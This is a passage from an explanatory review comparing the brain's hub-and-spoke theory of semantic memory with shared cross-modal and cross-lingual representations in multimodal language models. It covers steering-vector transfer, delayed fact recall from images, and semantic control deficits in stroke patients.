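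This seems to contradict *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which connected an image encoder to a small Gemma model and found that pictures matched the model's language features only from about layer 18 of 26. But the study compared pictures with text features from the same layer. If a picture enters the model already resembling text from the middle layers, it will match poorly at layer 2, where the words are only partly processed, and better in later layers, even if it hardly changes. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that some language models do not show this delay.

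Whether a model's representations of images move closer to those of text depends on its design. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compared models that take in image tokens alongside words with models that inject image information separately at many layers. Image representations gradually moved towards the region that text occupies in the first kind, but stayed apart from it at every layer in the second.

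Similar hidden states also do not necessarily mean similar processing. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models the same five tasks with pictures and with text, such as counting objects in an image or words in a list. On average, only 18% of the components that mattered most were common to both versions. The components that handled the question and produced the answer were still interchangeable between versions, but those that processed the picture or the list were not.

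Nikankin and colleagues found that the models' representations of pictures came to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, too late to help much with the answer. Copying those later representations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. This suggests that the resemblance is useful to the models, but that they do not fully benefit from it in ordinary use.

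*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) examined LLaMA-Omni, a model for speech and text, and found high similarity between its representations of spoken and written versions of the same questions across most pairs of layers. On one set of questions, every speech layer was most similar to text layer 15. Such widespread similarity is weak evidence for a hub in any particular place.

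### Separate regions with shared directions

Krojer's method, like the first inequality, compares a picture only with text. Neither asks whether the picture is closer to its caption than to other pictures. An invented example, with only three numbers in each hidden state, shows why this matters. The first number is large for all text, the second is large for all pictures, and the third is 1 for happy and −1 for sad:

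| Input | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Happy sentence | (10, 0, 1) |
| Sad sentence | (10, 0, −1) |
| Happy picture | (0, 10, 1) |
| Sad picture | (0, 10, −1) |

The happy picture has a cosine of about 0.01 with the happy sentence and −0.01 with the sad one, so the first inequality holds. But its cosine with the sad picture is 0.98. Text and pictures are far apart, much like the arrangement Wu and colleagues presented as the alternative to their hypothesis. Steering would still work perfectly, because the happy sentence minus the sad sentence is (0, 0, 2), and adding this to the sad picture produces the happy picture.

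Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found something much like this in real models. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each of which uses the same weights to generate text and images token by token. For each of eight concepts, they built 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images that differed only in that concept, such as a happy and a sad person. They averaged the difference in hidden states across the sentence pairs to get one steering vector, and across the image pairs to get another.

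In UniAR's middle layers, after the researchers subtracted the overall average, the typical happy image was more than ten times closer to the typical sad image than to the typical happy sentence. The other concepts showed the same separation. Without that subtraction, any text and any image had a cosine of about 0.65, so a high raw cosine can mean little. Despite this separation, the happy–sad vectors from text and images had a cosine of 0.47, while cosines between random directions stay within about 0.03 of zero.

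Text vectors also steered images, and image vectors also steered text. Zeng and colleagues measured these effects by having an AI judge compare steered outputs with unsteered ones. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84% of the effect on images that image vectors had, and image vectors had 74% of the effect on text that text vectors had. This goes beyond Wu's tests, which always steered with words. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, but mainly because the image vectors were weak.

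Some transfers were surprisingly rich. A vector for formal rather than colloquial writing put people in images in more formal clothes, and one that switched text from English to French added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters to images. In the other direction, a vector for low image resolution made UniAR's text shorter and less certain, and the text described things as "blurry".

Transfer varied by concept. Size transferred well from text to images but poorly from images to text, with average recoveries of 112% and 32%. Left and right hardly transferred at all, but their vectors mostly failed even within a single modality, so this is weak evidence about what text and images share. In Emu3.5, text and image vectors were almost at right angles for every concept except colour, yet text vectors still steered its images, so a shared direction like the third number in the example cannot be the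 whole mechanism there.

Steering from text can also improve how models interpret pictures. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains of up to 7.3% on questions about spatial relations and 3.3% on counting. These gains and Zeng's results support Wu's claim that models use what text and images have in common, but not the stronger idea that there is a single place where a photograph and its caption become nearly the same. That idea has better support for translations between languages, where Wu and colleagues found high cosine similarities even before they subtracted the baseline.

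## Amodal meaning compared with meaning anchored in text

A shared representation of several kinds of input can still be closer to one kind than to the others. In many language models, the representations in the middle layers are closest to English words. Hub theorists do not claim that the human hub has a similar bias. To compare what the two hubs contain, we first need a clearer idea of the forms a concept could take.

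### Four formats for a concept

| Format | How a system would represent a duck |
|---|---|
| Amodal | An abstract code for "duck" that belongs to no sense and no language |
| Transmodal | One pattern that the system can reach from the sight, sound or name of a duck |
| Multimodal | Separate visual, auditory and verbal patterns, with links between them |
| Text-anchored | One pattern that the system can reach from any input, but that lies close to the word "duck" |

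These formats overlap, since a transmodal code could be either amodal or text-anchored.

Hub theorists originally called the hub amodal because it mediates between all the modalities but belongs to none. Lambon Ralph explains that they changed the term because other researchers associated it with abstract symbols that have no basis in the senses. Chiou and Lambon Ralph reject the view that knowledge consists purely of such symbols. According to the theory, the hub distils a transmodal code from what people see, hear, do and read.

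Lambon Ralph compares forming a concept to baking. Croissants and buttered crumpets contain the same ingredients, but they differ because the baker follows a different recipe to combine them. Similarly, the spokes supply the features of a concept, and the hub determines how they combine.

He also borrows an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose four things have the features ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Any two share two features, but no feature belongs to all four. If A is a shape, B a sound, C a movement and D a name, no single sense can identify the group. A hub could represent the four things as similar without storing a feature that defines them.

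Results from language models support different formats for different inputs. Models with one dominant training language use a text-anchored code across languages. For text and pictures, the evidence is closer to the multimodal format, with some shared structure. Zeng and colleagues found that representations of pictures were much closer to each other than to those of matching text, although the same steering vectors worked on both.

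Wu and colleagues did not run the anchoring test on images or audio, because the models they used had no suitable visual or auditory tokens to compare with English words. They showed that a picture's hidden states can resemble the right words, which is a weaker result and does not establish that pictures are anchored in text the way Chinese is anchored in English.

### A shared space with no main language

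BLOOM, which was trained on a balanced mixture of languages, represented translations similarly even though its middle layers had no clear anchor language. Of the models Wu studied, it is therefore the best candidate for having representations that aren't tied to any particular language.

BLOOM takes in only text, so its internal representations could be neutral between French and Chinese and still depend entirely on how people write about things. The human theory claims much more, that the hub is neutral between the word "duck" and the sight of one.

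BLOOM also barely distinguished correct logical formulas from ones with the names swapped. The model with the most neutral representations in Wu and colleagues' experiments therefore had the weakest evidence of capturing meaning in detail. They suggest that more capable models may share representations more, since BLOOM has an older design and saw less training text.

### Where numbers go

Semantic dementia largely spares simple knowledge of numbers, and Lambon Ralph attributes the understanding of quantity to the parietal lobes. Language models have no separate region for numbers and process "5+3" in the same layers as other text.

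The two hubs therefore seem to differ in what they cover, but the evidence from models is not clear-cut. The extra similarity between a sum in digits and the same sum in words was high in the early and middle layers but fell almost to zero in later layers. Anchoring to English number words was also weak. A model may use a shared code for digits and words in only part of the calculation.

Wu and colleagues themselves doubt that words are a good medium for arithmetic. The Danish word for 92, *tooghalvfems*, expresses the number as 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20, and the Kalam language has a base-23 number system. A model that calculated in the words of its main language could inherit such complications, which have nothing to do with quantity.

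### Things without names

If a model's understanding of pictures depends on words, it should have trouble with things that have no name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested this by showing models two images. They marked a point in the first and asked which of four points in the second corresponded to it. Some points had ordinary names, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame.

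They also asked models to match common shapes such as stars, invented squiggles, celebrity faces, and faces of people who do not exist. The models either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. As a third measure, the researchers ignored the models' answers and compared the hidden states of the image patches, choosing the option most similar to the marked item at whichever layer gave the best results.

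The table gives the percentage correct for the version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the model had to match | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Invented shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
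| Celebrities' faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The invented shapes give the clearest result. The model's hidden states contained enough information to match 86% of them, but its best answers were right only 57% of the time, and reasoning in words made its answers less accurate. Object parts show a similar but smaller effect. The faces are much weaker evidence for this model, because its answers fell short of its hidden states by about the same amount for celebrities (7.6 points) as for unknown people (8.4 points). Unknown faces were harder mainly because they were less distinct in the hidden states themselves.

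The logit lens helps explain the difference. As a star's representation passed through the layers, the word closest to it changed from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star". The squiggles produced no comparable sequence. Models matched unfamiliar shapes much better after Shahgir and colleagues taught them arbitrary names for the shapes.

Training the models directly on the matching task worked even better, although the lens then showed fewer distinct words for the shapes. The models had apparently learned to compare the pictures without naming them. Their dependence on words therefore comes from ordinary training, and other training can change it.

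People do not seem to need names for this kind of task. J.G., the most severely affected patient in Patterson's group of 14, could still copy an abstract figure although she had lost most of her concepts. In the hub-and-spoke theory, an unnamed object also has a place in the hub, because concepts draw on an object's look, sound and use as well as its name.

### Text first, or everything together

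The difference in format may come from the order of learning. Babies see, hear and handle things for months before they say their first word, and they then hear many words while the thing named is in view. Most multimodal models learn from text first, and engineers add images afterwards.

An earlier model gives some reason to think that learning from text and experience together matters. *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* describes how Andrews and colleagues trained a statistical model on about 8,000 short texts and on lists of features for 456 concepts. They trained versions on each source alone, on both together, and on both independently. Joint learning organised the concepts differently from either source alone, and independent learning did not reproduce that organisation. However, the feature lists were a substitute for experience, and the model had no sensory input.

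If joint learning makes the human hub neutral, language models that learn from text and images together should also have a more neutral code. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four built from existing language models. Using 10,000 captioned photographs, they measured the cosine similarity between hidden states for text and images.

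In Chameleon, the typical similarity between text and image hidden states stayed below 0.10 in every layer, so the two were almost at right angles. In Emu3, it began at about 0.2 and fell to zero. In a version of LLaVA, which learned text first, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When the researchers grouped similar hidden states into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only text or only images, while LLaVA's later layers had mixed clusters. The other three adapted models behaved like LLaVA.

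This is compatible with Wu's finding that, in Chameleon, photographs were more similar to their own captions than to other captions. Like the happy and sad pictures in the invented example, Chameleon's images can lie far from all text and still be slightly closer to the right caption.

Serra and colleagues suggest that, besides training history, the separation may come from having to generate images as well as text, and from image encoders that capture local visual detail rather than what a picture is about. Two of the adapted models, Janus and VILA-U, can generate images and still mix them with text, so generating images is not enough to cause the separation. But the encoders also differed between models, so the comparison cannot distinguish their effect from that of training history.

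A model's design also seems to matter. According to *Gestalt* (2026), models that use an adapter only slightly change the space the language model had already learned, while models that put text and images into one set of tokens change it more. The Gestalt model mixes visual and textual tokens more thoroughly than the models it was compared with. Joint training can therefore remove the advantage text gets from coming first, but it does not guarantee a common code.

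### What pictures add to knowledge of categories

The 2004 hub-and-spoke network learned from pictures and descriptions together, and the categories it formed matched neither those in the pictures nor those in the descriptions. A model that learns from text first might keep the categories it learned from text, even after training on millions of pictures.

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in seven pairs of models, each made up of a language model and a version of it with further training on images. They studied taxonomic knowledge, or knowledge of what kind of thing something is, such as that a dog is a mammal.

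The main test used only text. A model might be given a description of a scene with a dog on a surfboard and asked whether the scene contained any mammals. It also answered four questions that replaced "mammals" with a wrong category, such as "fruits", and got credit only if all five answers were right. In six of the seven pairs, the version with visual training did better.

When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs performed about equally well, which suggests that neither had more knowledge of categories. They also measured how similar each model's output vectors were for each pair of concepts. These similarities had a correlation of at least 0.95 between the two models in every pair.

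The differences appeared when the models had to apply their stored knowledge. In the pair examined most closely, visual training made it easier to separate the hidden states for questions with a correct category from those for questions with a wrong one. The model with visual training also did better when members of a category looked alike, as horses and other equines do. This relationship was weaker and not significant in the text-only model.

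These results fit the idea that text sets the structure and pictures help the model apply it. But the comparison of output vectors used only isolated words and did not cover the middle layers, where Wu and colleagues place the hub. Visual training might have changed those layers in ways the comparison missed.

### Do limited resources lead to a hub?

Wu and colleagues think it unsurprising that brains and language models both have a hub, since both have limited resources. They make the argument only briefly. In full, it needs four steps:

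1. Brains and language models have limited resources.
2. Different types of input often have the same meaning, so processing each type separately would duplicate work.
3. A system with limited resources will learn to process the common meaning once.
4. To do this, it needs a hub.

Brains and language models both have limits, but of different kinds. Long connections in a brain take up space and use energy. A language model has a fixed number of parameters, and the distance between them doesn't matter, so the same solution may not be the most efficient for both.

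The second step is more convincing for translations than for pictures. A Chinese sentence and its English translation mean nearly the same thing, while a photograph contains many details that its caption leaves out. A model that has to reproduce the photograph must also represent those details, so it gains less from sharing a representation between the photograph and its caption.

Some direct evidence supports the third step. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) proposed that BERT, an early language model from Google, aligned its languages because it had too few parameters to treat each one separately. In small experiments, the number of parameters and the length of training both affected how well the languages aligned. But the alignment disappeared when the researchers reversed the word order of one language, even though the model was no larger. A shortage of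 parameters helped only when the languages shared a structure the model could use.

Chameleon is another difficulty for the idea that limited parameters drive sharing, because its parameters are limited too and it still keeps text and images in separate regions. The suggestion that more capable models share more also fits poorly with this idea, although capability is not the same as size.

The fourth step is the weakest. As *Controlled Semantic Cognition* emphasises, Jackson and colleagues gave all seven of their networks equal resources, and the network with only direct links did not develop a hub under this limit. The researchers had to build the common route into the design.

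The need to translate may better explain what brains and models have in common. In the human theory, the hub develops its code as it learns to get from a thing's appearance to its name and back. A multilingual model also benefits from using what it learned in one language to predict text in another, and by design it already has a common route, because every input goes through the same layers. This explanation still depends partly on limits, since an unlimited system could memorise each language separately.

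The explanation is even simpler for models with an adapter. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes captioning models in which engineers train only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. Because the language model stays fixed, the connector can improve the captions only by producing vectors that the language model can already use. Those vectors should therefore have something in common with the ones for words.

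The training that connected LLaVA's image encoder to its language model did not directly reward similarity between image and text representations, but the encoder, CLIP, had already been trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's training cannot fully explain the similarity, since Krojer and colleagues got sensible matches from an encoder trained without text. Even then, the adapter between the encoder and the language model was trained to produce input for the language model.

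When an adapter forces text and images together in a model, their shared representation may be real and useful, but it is weak evidence about whether intelligent systems tend to develop hubs on their own. The shared representations of translations are better evidence, because no adapter forces Chinese and English together. Jointly trained models are also better evidence, and they share less between text and images.

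### Whether language attracts the other modalities

An adapter's task is easier if pictures and text already have a similar structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that separately trained models of text, images and sound arrive at similar relations between concepts, and that language has no special place among these modalities. An image network and a text model might both represent ducks as closer to swans than to hammers, even if their vectors for a duck are completely different.

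Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, go further and propose that the other modalities converge on the structure of language. The name refers to Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language are the limits of his world. They compared 58 models, 29 for language, 22 for images and 7 for point clouds, which record the shapes of objects as points in three dimensions. Almost all the models had learned from only one modality.

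Their measure uses nearest neighbours in two models' representations. To compare a language model with an image model, they take one of 1,024 image-text pairs and find the ten pairs whose texts are most similar to its text. They then find the ten nearest neighbours of each of those pairs by image. The test succeeds if the original pair is among these neighbours. They also run the test in the opposite order, starting with the images.

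Trips that began with text succeeded 57.7% of the time on average, and trips that began with images 56.6%. Starting with text gave the higher success rate for 83% of the pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues interpret this difference as vision moving towards language.

The difference is only about one percentage point, and it does not show that models converge during training, because the researchers compared only finished models. The difference also did not grow with model size, as one might expect if larger models were converging. It was larger between point clouds and images (4.6 points), where language is not involved.

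The paper's simulation offers a less dramatic explanation. It showed that a difference in density alone can make trips in one direction succeed more often, and the representations of texts were among the most tightly packed. The result might therefore reflect how closely a model packs its representations, regardless of what they mean. Following text and image models through training would be a better test. If the models are converging on language, the structure of the image models should move towards that of the text models, which should change little.

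Even a clear result would not show that a single model contains a hub. Two separately trained models can represent the same pattern of similarities with completely different vectors, which researchers then need a transformation to match. Wu and colleagues claim that a single model places inputs with the same meaning near each other without a transformation.

### Matching models to brains

Researchers can also compare models with the brain directly. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used brain scans of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, from "table" to "emotion". Each person saw the concepts in three formats, one per session: as a word in a sentence, as a word surrounded by related words, and as a picture with the word beside it.

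For each tiny volume of brain tissue, the researchers recorded how strongly it responded to all 180 concepts in each session. They correlated these responses between each pair of sessions and averaged the three correlations to get a score for semantic consistency. For example, a volume would score highly if it always responded more to "bird" than to "art". The most consistent volumes formed three regions on the left side of the brain: one in the temporal lobe, one in the lower frontal lobe, and one on the underside of the brain, near areas for vision.

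They then used the hidden states of 15 models, some trained only on text and others on text and images, to predict the brain's responses. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the more consistent an area was across the three formats, the better the models predicted it. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for words surrounded by related words. For pictures, tested only with the models that accept images, it was 0.17, because these models also predicted visual areas that were not consistent.

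The region on the underside is the most informative because the models' predictions there improved with semantic consistency (an average correlation of 0.33) but hardly at all with how strongly the tissue responded to language (0.01). The models therefore do more than match the brain's language system. Ryskina and colleagues also compared the pattern of similarities between concepts in the models and in the brain, and found that adding pictures brought the two closer, most clearly in this region.

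But the pictures always came with the concept's name, and participants had to think about what it meant. Some of the consistency across the three formats may therefore come from reading the same word in each. Pictures without labels would better test whether these regions hold concepts independently of language.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), examines what in the models makes such predictions possible. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, then used those features to predict brain activity in eight people listening to stories. Middle layers gave the best predictions, and features related to meaning, used without those for grammar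 or word form, achieved 94% of the best performance.

The result from Guo and colleagues supports the idea that the middle layers of a language model are rich in meaning. It cannot show that the meaning is independent of text, because they studied text-only models and looked only at the brain's language network.

Neither comparison can establish the format of the code. Both studies fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's hidden states, and such a formula can work whether those states lie close to English words or to no words at all. Text also contains much information about which things are alike, since people write about ducks and swans in similar ways. A text-anchored model could therefore predict activity in a transmodal brain region very well, even if the model and the region represent a duck in different formats.

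## Regions and layers: how information reaches and leaves each hub

The brain's hub is a region with its own cells, and some mental work, such as copying an abstract figure, bypasses it. A language model has no such region, because every token, even a comma, goes through every layer. The middle layers, where translations have similar representations, also process grammar and word order. The model's hub is therefore at most a set of directions within the hidden states of those layers.

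The spokes differ even more. A visual spoke in the brain stores knowledge and exchanges signals with the hub in both directions. In an adapter model such as LLaVA, the image encoder sends signals to the language model but receives none back. Words have no separate encoder, so the first and last layers of the language model act as the verbal spoke.

### A picture of a dog and the word "dog"

When someone looks at a photograph of a dog, their visual areas send signals to the hub, which activates the other spokes, so the person can think of barking, the feel of fur and the name. If they hear the word "dog" instead, auditory areas send signals to the hub, which reactivates visual knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues describe the 2004 network as filling in a dog's features from its name in this way.

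In LLaVA, the vectors for the photograph come before the question. Attention carries information from them to the words of the question and on to the last position, where the model produces "dog". The model can then write that dogs bark. But no information goes back to the image encoder, whose output is the same whether the question is about the dog or the grass behind it.

LLaVA's image encoder does not run when the model reads the word "dog". The language model can still describe fur and floppy ears, because people have written about them, and its hidden state may share some directions with those for pictures of dogs. LLaVA can turn a picture into words, but it cannot use a word to recreate the vectors that the encoder would have produced from a photograph. A model that generates images can draw the dog from the word.

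### Settling and passing through

A hub-and-spoke network can correct an early error as its activity settles. If the first signals from a blurred photograph of a dog push the hub towards the pattern for a wolf, activity from the spokes can still pull it towards the pattern for a dog, and the hub's corrected pattern then changes activity in the spokes. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, runs each layer once for each position. A later layer can correct an earlier layer's mistake, but the earlier layer does not run again with the corrected information.

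The two designs seem closer in another respect. The best network that Jackson and colleagues tested had a few shortcuts between the spokes and the hub, and a transformer has residual connections, which carry a hidden state past each step of processing:

- new hidden state = old hidden state + the change that the step computes

*Controlled Semantic Cognition* compares the shortcuts with residual connections and finds them only partly alike. Both can make a deep network easier to train. But a residual connection copies everything in one layer to the next, while a shortcut joins one unit to another with a weight that the network has to learn. Shortcuts also run in both directions, whereas residual connections run only forward and so give the hub no way to influence a spoke.

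Because the old state is carried forward by default, a picture's representation can pass through many layers with little change. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) followed 100 pictures through PaliGemma, a small Google model with 18 layers. The hidden states for image patches hardly changed between neighbouring layers in the first ten, and in later layers the cosine similarity between neighbours was still about 0.91. The hidden states for text changed much more, with a sharp jump at layer 7.

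The researchers also copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. Doing this at the image positions barely affected the output, while doing it at the text positions changed it completely. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the text positions included the last one, which the model uses to produce its answer. The small changes from layer to layer are better evidence that PaliGemma changes its image representations little and that the text positions use them in late layers.

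### Facts that are harder to recall from a picture

Many vision language models can name a building in a photograph and can answer a question about it when given its name, but fail when given the photograph instead of the name. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) measured this gap and proposed that a model uses part of its capacity to identify the subject, which leaves less for recalling the fact.

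In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on questions such as who invented the thing in a picture. They first asked each model what the picture showed and discarded the question if the answer was wrong, so failures to recognise the subject could not explain the results. They then compared the answers with those given when the name replaced the picture, using the original language model for adapter models and the same model for those trained on text and images together. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures than with names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first.

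| Model | Name | Picture | Name, after reasoning | Picture, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Venhoff and his colleagues attribute the gap to where a language model stores facts. When the model processes the text "Perito Moreno Glacier", the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in its early layers add stored facts about the glacier, including that it is in Argentina. If a model identifies the glacier in a picture only in its middle layers, the signal has already passed the layers that would have added the country.

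They tested this explanation in three ways. First, they disturbed the input and traced which parts of each model mattered for the answer. The original language models relied on early layers at the position of the name and on later layers at the end of the prompt. When given a picture, the LLaVA models relied only on those later layers, whereas Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

Next, they trained simple classifiers to identify what a picture showed from the hidden states in each layer. In the LLaVA models the classifiers did poorly until the middle or late layers, but in Gemma and Qwen they did well throughout. Qwen also uses an adapter, so a model can have an adapter without this delay. The researchers think Qwen avoided the delay because it was trained on images and text for much longer.

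Finally, they took 100 questions that each LLaVA model had got wrong and its original language model had got right. They copied the output of the language model's early MLPs into LLaVA, which recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied it to random positions. The copied output came from a model that had read the name, so it may have given LLaVA the subject's identity as well as the missing facts. The experiment shows that LLaVA lacked something those layers normally supply, but it doesn't show that timing was the only reason.

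Newer models still show the gap. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that scores dropped by about 8 to 28 points when questions about cultural objects came with a picture instead of a name. GPT-5.2, a strong model overall, had the largest drop. The comparison included pictures the models failed to recognise, so it does not separate failures of recognition from failures of recall.

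### Too late or in the wrong form

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, found a similar delay in LLaVA-1.5. The logit lens began to decode non-English text into English words in layers 1–5, but decoded image patches into object names only after layer 20. Replacing the picture with noise hardly changed the early shift towards English.

Both of these estimates depend on the logit lens. Wu and colleagues found that in Llama-3 the correct English word became more probable than chance only at about layer 17. Du's measure counted any English word, so it may have picked up a general drift towards English before the model had computed the meaning. The lens also misses much of the information in image patches, and Krojer and colleagues could match most patches to suitable words from the earliest layers, including in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

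This can be consistent with the idea that information from pictures arrives too late, because the two teams looked in different places. Krojer's team examined the image patches, while Venhoff's classifiers used the hidden states at the words of the question, so they measured when information about the picture reached those words. A patch can also match "tower" long before the model has combined enough patches to tell which tower it is.

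Krojer's results suggest another explanation. The early MLPs learned to add facts to words in their initial form, so they may not respond to image patches, which already resemble partly processed text when they arrive. The image information would then arrive early enough, but in a form those layers cannot use. This remains a conjecture, because Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the matches they found affect a model's answers.

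If timing or form is the problem, changing the early layers should help. Du and colleagues trained the first ten layers of LLaVA-1.5 to keep their image states close to those of a separate image network. On one set of questions in seven languages, the smaller model's average rose from 32.2% to 35.6%, compared with 33.4% after ordinary training on the same data. Training the early layers without the image network lowered the average to 30.8%. The gain therefore came from the image network's guidance, though this guidance might have helped by preserving visual detail rather than by making the picture's meaning available sooner.

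Feeding later states back into earlier layers is a more direct substitute for the brain's return connections, but doing so with image states is evidently not enough for recalling facts. When Nikankin and colleagues tried it, accuracy on this task rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, less than the average gain across their five tasks. In Venhoff's LLaVA models, the same technique recovered 13% of the lost accuracy, less than copying to random positions did.

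### Written words and drawings as feedback

A model can also send information back to its first layer by writing it down. Once it has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is part of its input, and the early MLPs can process it like any other name. In Venhoff's experiment, telling models to reason first helped most of them more with pictures than with names. It closed the gap in Pixtral-12B and GPT-4o, but made LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly worse.

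This loop carries less information at a time than the one in the brain, where hub and spokes can exchange many signals at once before a person says anything. A language model generates only one token at a time. Each new token can draw on the hidden states already computed for the picture but cannot revise them, and the loop helps only if the model writes the right tokens.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, studied four recent models that reason at length before they answer. On questions that required knowledge about a pictured person, place or thing, 76.3% of the errors began with the model misidentifying the subject. Given the subject's name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. In these models, the main difficulty is recognising the subject rather than recalling facts about it.

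Adding text to the model's reasoning helped much more when the text described a distinctive detail. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had ended in a wrong identification and inserted a sentence just before the first wrong name. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while a distinctive detail raised it by 13.3. In a painting of two bearded men, for example, a pair of keys identifies one of them as Saint Peter. Inserting such a detail after the wrong name still raised accuracy by 7.2 points.

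A model that generates images could in principle supply visual feedback too. After reading "dog", it could draw one and then process the drawing as input, which is the closest a language model comes to reactivating a visual spoke. But it would have to generate a whole picture, which takes hundreds of tokens in some designs, and the drawing could contain only information already in the model. Researchers could test whether drawing helps by asking the model about details that people seldom mention in writing, such as how a dog's legs fold when it lies down, and comparing its answers with and without a drawing.

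### Whether people have the same trouble

Most people have recognised an actor's face but been unable to say who it was until someone mentioned a film. Warrington's patient with the basket is a more extreme case. He could retrieve some knowledge from a name but not from an image, and the models show the same pattern.

There is little sign that pictures generally reach human knowledge too late. People with semantic dementia usually do better with pictures than with words. In the MEG experiment on words and pictures, the patterns common to both appeared at least as early for pictures as for words, though the experiment tested broad categories, not facts about a particular building.

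Late recognition also matters less in the brain because signals travel both into the temporal pole and back out within a fraction of a second, so a region that stores knowledge can respond after another has identified the object. Someone who is slow to recognise an actor's face can still remember what the actor is famous for, because recognition does not have to happen before a fixed stage of processing. Everyday failures to remember this seem to come more from trouble reaching the knowledge than from late recognition, and some stroke patients have a severe form of that trouble.

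### Knowledge that patients cannot control

Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia*, gave the same tests to patients with semantic dementia and patients with semantic aphasia, whose strokes had damaged regions involved in semantic control. The two groups had similar scores, but for different reasons. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, summarise the differences that this and later work found:

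| | Semantic dementia | Semantic aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| The same concept in different tests | Patients tend to fail on it each time | Results vary with the test |
| Cues | Make little difference | Help considerably, while misleading cues do harm |
| Familiarity | Strongly affects naming and understanding | Often has little or no effect |
| Naming errors | More failures to answer | More associated words, such as "nuts" for a squirrel |
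| Reasoning and planning | Mostly normal until late in the disease | Patients who do worse also understand less |

Cues help patients with semantic aphasia, so these patients evidently still have much of the knowledge they fail to produce. They struggle most when a task calls for something other than the obvious association. In *Training flexible conceptual retrieval in stroke aphasia*, patients chose an object to bash in a nail. Their average score was 92.4 when the choices included the usual tool, a hammer, and 61.7 when the best choice was something like a brick.

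Control also matters for ordinary judgements about words. In *The Neural Processes Underpinning Flexible Semantic Retrieval in Visual and Auditory Modalities*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that connecting "dog" with "cat" takes little control, but connecting "dog" with "chipmunk" takes more. They scanned 27 people who heard pairs of words and compared them with 31 who had read the same pairs. On half the trials, people knew beforehand whether to look for a common category or for things that occur together. Knowing this increased activity in the semantic control network in both groups. A separate network, used for difficult tasks of all kinds, was more active for spoken words, probably because they were harder to make out in a noisy scanner.

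The distinction is less clear in patients. *Emotion and location cues bias conceptual retrieval* reports that nine of its ten patients with semantic aphasia had some wider impairment of planning or reasoning, so their response to cues may not depend on semantic control alone. Rogers and colleagues also expect poor control to make activity in the hub noisy, which would make similar concepts harder to tell apart, much as damage to the hub does. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* identifies four main theories of why stroke patients cannot access their knowledge and concludes that none explains all the findings.

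Some of the failures that Min and colleagues studied resemble semantic aphasia. They chose pictures that a model identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so the model must have had the relevant knowledge, and a clue often helped it succeed. But the resemblance is partly a product of the method. A model's word choices are partly random, and each clue had to be enough for another model to name the subject without seeing the picture, so it gave away more than the first sound of a word does.

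### Storing and selecting in a transformer

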